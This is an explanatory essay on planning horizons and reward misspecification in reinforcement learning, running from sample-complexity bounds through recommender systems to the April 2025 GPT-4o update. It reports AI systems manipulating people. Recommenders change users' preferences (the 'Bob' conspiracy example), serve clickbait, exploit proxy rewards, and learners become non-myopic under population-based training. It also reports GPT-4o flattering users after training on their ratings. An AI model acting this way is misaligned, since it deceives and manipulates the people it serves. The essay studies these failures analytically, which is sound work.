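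Later, *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) removed the horizon from the bound entirely, but the new bound grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) gave the first such method that also runs in polynomial time. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then reached the theoretical minimum for very high accuracy. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

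| Result | Episodes sufficient for accuracy ε | Depends on H? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴ log³H / ε³ | Slightly |
| Li, Wang and Yang | (SA)^O(S) / ε⁵ | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | S⁹A³ / ε² | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | No |
| Minimum for any method | SA / ε² | No |

The last column makes these results look more relevant to practice than they are. With ten states, two actions and an ε of 0.1, the minimum is about 2,000 episodes, but the newest bound is about 8 billion, nearly all from the second term. The first term dominates only when ε is below about 0.000000025. The results are upper bounds, so a good method may need far fewer episodes, but nobody has proved this.

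The bounds also count episodes, not steps. An episode of a million steps gives the learner a thousand times as many observations as one of a thousand steps, and takes a thousand times as long to play. Because the total reward is limited to 1, ε is a share of what the agent could earn in a whole episode. A fixed error per step would be a much stricter target over a long horizon.

If the agent can see its position, the lock is a small problem in this sense, with 21 positions and two actions, and a learner that explores systematically can open it quickly. Random play takes a million tries because it makes no use of what earlier tries revealed. None of these bounds covers Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent sees a vast number of different screens and has to guess which are alike.

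### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

A short planning horizon saves effort. When the planner's model of the world is inaccurate, a short horizon can also produce a better policy, even judged by the designer's long-term goal.

For example, suppose a planner can take 10 points now or follow a fifty-step route to a prize of 30. Its model puts the chance of getting safely through each step at 99%, but the true chance is 95%. The planner therefore calculates that the route is worth 30 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 18 points, when it is really worth 2.3. If the planner doesn't discount future rewards, it takes the route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, it values the route at only 6.6 points, so it takes the 10 and does better.

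The error could also have made a good route look bad, but the two kinds of error don't cancel out. A planner chooses whatever looks best, so it tends to choose options that its model overrates. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a longer horizon gives the planner more ways to make this mistake. At γ = 0, the best policy depends only on immediate rewards, so errors about where actions lead can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies are best under some possible model, and a planner with little data is more likely to pick a wrong one.

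This resembles overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. A low discount factor acts as regularisation, limiting how closely the policy can fit the noise. In experiments on small random MDPs, Jiang and colleagues found that the best γ for planning was often lower than the γ they used to score the resulting policy, and that this best value rose with more data. The right horizon therefore depends on how much data the planner has as well as on what the designer wants.

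*Reward Tweaking*, by Tessler and Mannor (2020), includes a bound that shows how quickly model errors can grow. If the estimated probabilities are off by at most a small amount $\epsilon_P$ and the episodes are long, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a step. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\epsilon_P$ is 0.001. At γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.045, compared with a highest possible value of 10. At γ = 0.99, it can be almost 5, compared with a highest possible value of 100. A horizon ten times as long therefore makes the possible error about 110 times larger, or 11 times larger relative to what the agent can earn.

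Noisy returns are a further problem for neural networks, and they held back Li and colleagues' zone-visiting robot at γ = 1. The robot earned a point for each zone, so rare rewards weren't the cause. Standard PPO also did better with a γ below 1 in the other two tasks, and in two of the three it learned from less experience. The modified PPO closed the gap in final results, but at γ = 1 it generally learned more slowly than standard PPO at γ = 0.99. Part of the advantage of a short horizon therefore came from the learning algorithm, and better algorithms can reduce it.

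Tessler and Mannor found the same trade-off in a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Its undiscounted score was highest when they trained it at about γ = 0.99. It didn't plan far enough ahead at lower values, and training became unstable at higher ones.

### Changing the reward to suit the horizon

A designer can keep the horizon short and change the reward so that a short-sighted agent does what a far-sighted one would do. Tessler and Mannor call this reward tweaking. In their smallest example, going left earns 0.5 now and 0.5 on the next step, while going right earns nothing now and 2 on the next step. Going right earns more in total, but an agent prefers left if its discount factor γ is below 1/3.

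At γ = 0.2, left is worth 0.6 and right is worth 0.4. The designer can cancel the discount by multiplying every reward on the second step by 5. Left is then worth 1 and right is worth 2, their undiscounted totals, so the agent goes right. Multiplying the reward at step t by 1/γᵗ cancels the discount for any γ above 0. At γ = 0, nothing after the first step counts, so no multiplier can cancel the discount.

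But the multipliers grow quickly. At γ = 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away needs a multiplier of about 38,000, which would bring back the noise the designer wanted to avoid. The method therefore learns its substitute reward from pairs of past episodes, training it so that the episode with the higher true total reward also has the higher discounted sum. Reward models learn from human comparisons through the same kind of training, but here the comparisons come from a known reward and are always right.

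One test used a grid where an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Steps in a puddle in the middle give −0.5 instead. Crossing the grid gives a total reward of −6.5, but an agent with a discount factor γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and ends with −11. A substitute reward can lead such an agent to the goal without changing its γ.

Reward tweaking addresses only the short planning horizon. It takes the true total reward as given, so if that reward is misspecified, the short-sighted agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. In the boat race, reward tweaking would have helped an agent maximise the same flawed score.

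### Distant goals that say little about the next step

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) reports an experiment that found another drawback of training for distant goals. The experiment used policies that receive a goal as an input, such as a picture of how some blocks should end up. The training data are recordings of earlier behaviour without any rewards. For each recorded action, the training program picks a later state from the same recording and treats it as the goal. The policy then learns which action leads towards which goal.

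The program can pick a state from a few steps later or from much later as a training goal. To test the effect of this choice, the team used a perfect planner that gave every trained policy the same kind of nearby subgoals, so only the distance of the training goals varied. Policies that imitated the recorded actions were much worse at reaching nearby goals if they had been trained on distant ones. Policies trained with reinforcement learning were worse too, but usually by less.

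This happens because a distant goal often gives little information about what to do next. Suppose a robot has to put three objects in a box. All six possible orders end with the same picture. If the recordings contain each order equally often, the final picture gives only a one-in-three chance of guessing which object went in first. A picture taken just after the first object went in shows which one it was. A policy trained mainly on final pictures therefore learns to rely less on the goal, even when the goal is nearby.

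Zhou, Dong and Kao prove that, under standard assumptions, the information a future state carries about the present action never increases with distance. It falls wherever different paths merge, including when an agent makes a mistake and later corrects it. Reinforcement learning has a second source of guidance, its estimates of how much each action is worth for reaching the goal. But if the only reward comes at the goal and the agent discounts it, the difference in value between a good and a bad action also shrinks with distance.

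Distance alone doesn't explain all the results. Some policies did well with a mix of goals that included distant ones, and adding unrelated goals made every method worse. The team partly remedied the problem by training a policy on distant goals while making it respond to small changes in its situation the way a policy trained only on nearby goals does. This improved results across 16 simulated environments. Horizon here means the distance to the training goals, not the discount factor, so the finding doesn't show that raising γ has the same effect.

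### Reward errors that speed up learning

Designers may also have a reason to prefer a reward that is inaccurate for certain answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can get stuck on a mediocre answer because the reward for it is accurate.

In one example, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. The learner uses policy gradient, the usual method for training language models with rewards. In the simplest version, each output has a score that sets how likely it is relative to the others. The score changes at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The learner starts by giving the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best output 0.1% of the time. Their advantages are similar, 1.6 and 1.8, but the mediocre output's score rises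 89 times as fast because that output comes up much more often. Soon the learner gives the mediocre output almost every time, and the best output is rarer than before. Learning then nearly stops, because the learner rarely tries anything else.

If the designer instead scores the mediocre output at −1, that output does not become more likely, and the learner moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. The guaranteed relative saving is more modest. When the best output has an initial probability of one in a million, the two time bounds in the proof differ by a factor of only about three, ignoring constants.

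The false score doesn't change which output is best, so it isn't a misspecification in the sense used here, but it is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. A policy that gives the best output 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise scores higher on the proxy than a policy that always gives the mediocre output, but earns far less true reward. The proxy is therefore harmful rather than useful if training stops before it reaches the best output.

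The theorem assumes a very simple policy, exact calculations and a single prompt, so the team also tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model had to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was noticeably easier for the model at the start of training, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

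Partial credit solves the lock but can get in the way here, because an all-or-nothing reward works only if the learner sometimes earns it, and the language model already succeeded completely some of the time. Partial credit doesn't always get in the way, since in some of the team's other tests the model quickly learned both instructions with it, even though one was much easier.

The results also make it harder to judge a reward model by counting its mistakes. Shang and colleagues trained language models with 13 reward models and compared the outcomes with each reward model's accuracy. A measure that excluded mistakes unlikely to affect training usually predicted them better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the outcomes stayed below 0.4.

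### Objectives that take years to measure

A program can read a game's final score as soon as the game ends, but an objective such as a person's wellbeing takes much longer to observe. Suppose the designer of an app measures wellbeing with a survey one year after people start using the app. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, the survey result counts for 2.5% of its full value. At γ = 0.999, it counts for 69%, but the designer still has to wait a year for it. Ten rounds of training, each based on the results of the last, would take ten years with the survey, whereas they could take ten days with clicks as the measure.

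It would also be hard to learn much from each survey, because the app makes thousands of decisions about each user in a year, and a new job or an illness may affect the answer more than all those decisions combined. A designer therefore has good reason to use a measure that is available today, even one they know is flawed.

Wellbeing also has many parts, and people disagree about them. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes to settle such disagreements. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, their expectations about every objective differ by no more than ε. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least proportional to

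$$M N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, stresses that no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid the minimum once there are enough objectives or agents.

The agents in this bound are cooperative and perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and can use any system of messages. They don't have to start with the same beliefs. Nayebi argues that if even these agents need a lot of communication to agree, real people and machines will need at least as much. That is a fair argument for a lower bound, but the bound describes the worst case, where the pattern of agreement and disagreement between the agents maximises the communication they need. Real disagreements may be much easier to settle.

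The amounts of information are also small unless there are very many objectives. For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 1%, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, ignoring constant factors. That is far less than the data developers use to train a language model, although answers about what people value are harder to collect than ordinary text.

The number of possible situations matters more. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of this and a related paper, Nayebi explains that under more realistic assumptions about communication, the effort required also grows in proportion to the number of situations the objectives depend on. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world give about a million situations, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. For agents with limited computing power that learn from samples, the effort can grow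 exponentially with the number of situations when rare events matter.

Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large environments. The bounds support a narrower claim, that guaranteeing agreement about every rare case would take an impractical number of bits. They don't show how often the remaining disagreements would matter or how much harm they would do. They also leave out time, such as the year's wait for a wellbeing survey.

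The summary recommends agreeing on a few objectives and concentrating on situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. One candidate objective is corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct the system and switch it off. Nayebi's version has four safety objectives that always take priority over the task. Signs of wellbeing, such as whether the system encourages people to meet face to face, could rank below the safety objectives. It is unclear whether long-term studies could produce agreement on such signs.

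One reader objected that an agent with strict priorities would spend all its effort on the first priority unless it looked only a short way ahead. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives test single steps, such as whether the agent can reverse an action, and that only the task needs a long horizon. The safety objectives therefore require little computation, but single-step tests can miss harm that builds up gradually, such as the harm from the insulin policy that gives slightly too little at every dose.

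## Recommender systems: clicks now against value later

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or advertisements to show each person. Companies usually train these systems on clicks, likes and viewing time, because long-term effects on people are slow to measure. Google measured one long-term effect that the ads beside its search results had on people, and then halved the number it showed on phones.

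### How people learn to ignore advertisements

People who keep seeing poor ads become less likely to click on any ad, and people who see good ones become more likely to click. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google's search advertising team measured these changes, which they call ads blindness and sightedness.

Companies usually evaluate product changes with A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group keeps the old one. According to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, these tests typically last days or weeks, although the changes are meant to stay for months or longer. A company that adopts whatever earns most in a two-week test is optimising over two weeks, even if none of its software contains a discount factor.

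Suppose that halving the number of ads immediately cuts revenue by 20%, but gradually makes people up to 30% more willing to click. If the remaining gap closes by about 2% a day, revenue after t days, as a share of its old level, is

$$0.8 \times \left[1 + 0.3\left(1 - e^{-0.02t}\right)\right]$$

After two weeks, revenue is still 14% below its old level, so a team relying on a short test would reject the change. Revenue passes the old level after about 90 days and ends up 4% higher. Because the later gains also have to make up for the early losses, a planner that discounts daily revenue would show fewer ads only if its discount factor γ were above about 0.996, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 250 days.

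These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve is realistic. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and each time people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this shape.

Running an A/B test for longer doesn't isolate what people have learned, because the two groups still see different ads, which directly affects how often they click. This direct effect changes with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small changes can hide the learning effect.

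Google first solved this problem by showing both groups identical ads after the test. Any remaining difference then came from what people had learned during the test. But this method gave no results until the test was over, which could take several months.

The team therefore added a second experiment that showed the new version to a different random set of browsers each day. These browsers had almost always seen the old version before. Each day, the team could compare them with browsers that had seen the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day and differed only in what they had seen earlier, so the team could follow the learning as it happened.

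Each study took about three months, so the team had few results to build a model from. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, the conference paper on the same work, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that the quality of earlier ads drove the changes in people's behaviour. Quality here means how relevant an ad is and how good the page it links to is. Google used the model to add predicted long-term effects to the criterion it used to judge experiments, so a short test could account for changes that would take months to appear. Tessler and Mannor's reward tweaking is based on the same idea.

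In 2011, Google changed the auction that ranks its ads to give more weight to how satisfied people are after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

All of this evidence comes from Google employees describing their own product. The experiments also identified people by browser cookies, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses this problem. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that cookie bias would be unlikely to follow ad quality so closely, and that stronger treatments had larger effects.

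Google's objective remained revenue after the study. The error was that Google had been optimizing revenue over too short a horizon. Correcting this benefited users because annoying them eventually cost Google money.

### Clickbait at one step and at two

Clickbait, a headline or picture that promises more than the content delivers, can do well over a short horizon for the same reason. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use it as an example of harm that a longer horizon can prevent. Clickbait increases engagement at first, but then people lose trust in the recommendations and engage less.

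Suppose a viewer is either trusting or disillusioned. The recommender earns the following rewards, and its choice determines the viewer's state at the next step:

| | Good video | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting viewer** | 2 | 3 |
| **Disillusioned viewer** | 0 | 1 |
| **Viewer's next state** | Trusting | Disillusioned |

Clickbait always earns 1 more immediately than a good video, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead always shows it. If the viewer starts out trusting, this recommender earns 3 at the first step and 1 at each later step, for a total of 12 over ten steps. Showing only good videos would earn 20.

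A recommender that looks two steps ahead plans to show a good video now and clickbait next, for a total of 5. At the next step it replans and postpones the clickbait again, so it never shows any. The same kind of postponement made Lattimore and Hutter's two-step planner lose everything, but here it helps. If the recommender instead discounts over an unlimited future, good videos are the better choice when the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

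Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk on reinforcement learning at YouTube, report that the company explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The company could also have changed the reward, for example by counting minutes watched instead of clicks. That would stop rewarding videos that people abandon after a few seconds, but it wouldn't account for viewers who watch to the end, feel cheated and come back less often.

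A longer horizon prevents clickbait only if the damage eventually lowers the reward. If a video leaves people anxious but keeps them watching, training a recommender to maximise viewing time won't steer it away from that video, however long the horizon.

### When a recommender can change what people want

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward function stays the same whatever the system does. But recommendations can change people's interests, and therefore what they will click on later. To model this, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP):

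$$M = \langle S,\, \Theta,\, A,\, T,\, R_\theta \rangle$$

S and A are the usual sets of states and actions. Each θ in the set Θ is a possible "cognitive state" of the person, meaning anything that affects how they judge what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change both.

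The same action can now have several rewards, depending on which θ judges it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the person's judgment at each moment, because a click reflects what that person wants when they click. Over H steps, such a system maximises

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. It can reward a system for changing what a person wants. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one earns a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one earns 100. Doing nothing earns 0 and returns him to his original state.

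Showing Bob conspiracy theories therefore earns −100 in total over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. The table compares this with the clickbait example, assuming the recommender makes a new plan at every step.

| Horizon | Clickbait example | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Shows clickbait | Leaves him alone |
| 2 steps | Shows good videos | Both options earn 0 |
| 3 steps or more | Shows good videos | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist |

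With discounting, influencing Bob yields more total reward if γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as in the clickbait example. A system that faced both situations would show clickbait if γ were below 0.5 and conspiracy theories if it were above. The thresholds match only because of the numbers chosen for the clickbait example, but if they were merely close, raising γ would still remove one problem and create the other.

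The mathematics doesn't establish that influencing Bob is wrong. The original Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would always want to, so no policy is best for both. The same numbers could describe a music teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves every later one, and most people would approve of the teacher's influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that a different story can change our judgment of the same DR-MDP.

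### Why longer horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. The theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions, $R_{\theta_0}$ and $R_{\theta_1}$, in a finite, deterministic environment. The person starts with the first, and an action that the system can reach switches them permanently to the second. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an infinite future, $s_0$ the starting state and $s_1$ the state just after the switch. Suppose some policy π satisfies

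$$\bar r(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon$$

where $\Pi_0$ contains every policy that never makes the switch and ε is a positive number. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

The system loses reward once, when it switches someone, but gains reward at every later step. If the switch loses 1,000 points and then earns 1 extra point per step, the system recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. A larger loss only takes longer to recover. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he goes back to his old self when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem also describes only the best policies and doesn't show that a real recommender would find one.

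Earlier researchers had disagreed about horizons. Some recommended short ones to prevent systems from influencing people, while others gave examples of influence at a horizon of one step or suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained over fewer than N steps can't carry out a plan that takes N steps, such as teaching someone a complex idea.
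- It can make influence more worthwhile, because there is more time for the benefits to exceed the cost, as with Bob.
- It can reveal the long-term costs of influence, as with clickbait.

A particular kind of influence may involve any combination of these effects, so no horizon is safe in general.

Influence here means making a person's reward function develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing. "Doing nothing" is easy to define in the examples but hard to define on a real platform, where showing people nothing isn't a normal option.

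### Choosing whose judgment counts

Since changing the horizon can't solve the problem in general, Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which version of the person judges the system.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
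| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, with influence forbidden | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays immediately |
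| Privileged reward | One reward function treated as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could have | Often allows only doing nothing |

Scoring a system by the person's initial preferences can still cause harm, even though it seems to remove any reason for the system to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to convert him again. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

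Under final reward, a system earns more by influencing Bob even when it plans only one step ahead, because the objective uses only Bob's opinion after the system has changed it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this objective.

ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. It protects Bob only because it results in the system doing nothing.

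### Learners that were meant to be short-sighted

If long horizons encourage a recommender to change its users, a designer might set γ to 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that this doesn't always make a learner act myopically. They were interested in recommenders that predict clicks, which can become more accurate by making better predictions, but also by making their users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones.

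Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a whole point, so it increases the total discounted reward only when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0, an agent should always defect. Cooperation represents behavior the designer doesn't want, such as a recommender giving up some accuracy today to change its users. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

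Ordinary learners with γ = 0 passed. But many failed when the team added population-based training, a common method that trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The learners' algorithm still gave no weight to future rewards, but the replacement step compared their rewards after earlier choices had taken effect. Learners that had cooperated often scored higher, so they were copied more often.

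This happened even when the replacement step came after every round, so a longer timescale couldn't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggested that the method also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to get better rewards.

The researchers tested the two explanations separately. In one experiment, they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that adjusted each learner to maximise its total reward over a set number of rounds. Learners cooperated when that number was greater than one, but not when it was one.

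The other experiment had no outer algorithm and used Q-learning with γ = 0, which estimates the immediate reward for each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, most of its experience of cooperation came after earlier cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its experience of defection came after earlier defection, which earns −½. Cooperating could therefore look about as good as defecting, although defecting always earns more immediate reward.

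These results suggest that shortening an algorithm's horizon may not be enough to make it safe, because the whole training process can have a longer horizon than the algorithm inside it. For example, a company might train a recommender to predict the next click but keep whichever version retains the most users over a month. The monthly comparison could favour a version that changes its users, even though nobody trained it to do that. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but it has the same structure as their experiments.

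They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner would receive the benefit of each sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in the simple tests, but it didn't work in a simulated news service.

In that simulation, showing someone an article always increased their interest in the topic, and people used the service more if they liked what they saw. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was low. This resembles Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploit flaws that weaker ones miss.

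Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change people, it can't show how much real recommendations change them. It does show that a different training method can increase the change even when the measure of success stays the same.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Outside a simulator, researchers can't observe a person's true reward function, but they can ask people what they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

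At the time, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The table shows how the tweets it selected differed from the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of the recent tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
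| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so the study doesn't show that engagement is a poor guide to everything people want. For politics, however, the algorithm chose tweets that users said they wanted less.

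This problem seems to come more from a wrong objective than a short horizon. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. If angry tweets keep people coming back, a system that rewards engagement will keep showing them even with a longer horizon. Milli and colleagues had expected a company that tested its algorithms for user retention to make people happier and less angry. But readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including anger, sadness and anxiety.

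The audit looked at a single point in time, so it can't settle the question about planning horizons or show lasting effects on people's opinions. Milli and colleagues note that an earlier experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the platforms' ranking algorithms on users' hostility towards the other political side. The Twitter participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

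A later audit suggests one way the reward may go wrong. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted from those accounts. The latter correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found it slightly positive for Republicans.

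Epstein and colleagues think that replies may be part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they also replied to things they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. When someone argues with a post, the algorithm may therefore show them more posts like it. If so, the weights are wrong, as they are in some of Pan and colleagues' proxies, and giving replies less weight would address the problem more directly than lengthening the planning horizon. This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it by changing the weights. The engagement dataset is also small, with 961 events from 149 people.

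### The case for engagement signals

Platforms have good reasons to use engagement. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the goal of keeping people entertained is too general to determine which post to show next. A ranking program needs something it can predict for each post. Platforms have engagement data for almost everything a person sees, but few people answer surveys or click a "show less" button, so a system trained only on surveys would have much less to learn from.

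People's choices can also be better evidence of their preferences than survey answers. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. People also choose some of the material that critics blame on algorithms. Later research on YouTube's supposed "rabbit holes", for example, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites.

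Ranking by stated preferences also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues ranked roughly 20 tweets for each person by how much that person wanted to see them and kept the top ten. These contained less anger and less partisan material than Twitter's selection, but mainly because the ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The experiment may not show what a full feed ranked this way would look like, because it had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them.

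Many platforms already combine the two kinds of signal. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies predict survey answers and use the predictions to rank content, and that this can improve user retention. They also cite a study in which Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds. People liked and shared posts as much as before.

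If these findings hold up, platforms could give users more of what they ask for at little cost, much as Google did by showing fewer ads. But Milli and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive. A platform funded by advertising also has a reason to ignore survey answers when following them would reduce the time people spend on it. Unlike in Google's case, a longer planning horizon wouldn't remove that reason if the time people spent there never recovered.

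## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on immediate approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

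In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes a change to the reward. The training therefore had both a badly specified objective and a short planning horizon. People's approval of an answer is only a proxy for whether the answer is good for them, and OpenAI measured that approval before anyone could know how the advice had turned out.

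### The new reward signal

OpenAI updates a model by first training it to imitate good responses and then training it with reinforcement learning. The second stage uses several reward signals, which measure such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's resulting behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

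A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If another change adds a signal with the same scores and weight as the ratings, the primary signal's share falls to 60%. The flattering answer then wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although the honest answer would still have won with either change alone.

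OpenAI knew what it had changed and that the new model was more sycophantic, but it only suspected the cause. It called its explanation an early assessment, said that each change "may have played a part" and thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model with one change left out, which would have tested the explanation directly. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

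It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison, in a blog post named after OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company appeared to be using them in this way for the first time. But OpenAI had described teaching models with such ratings as normal practice in its first statement.

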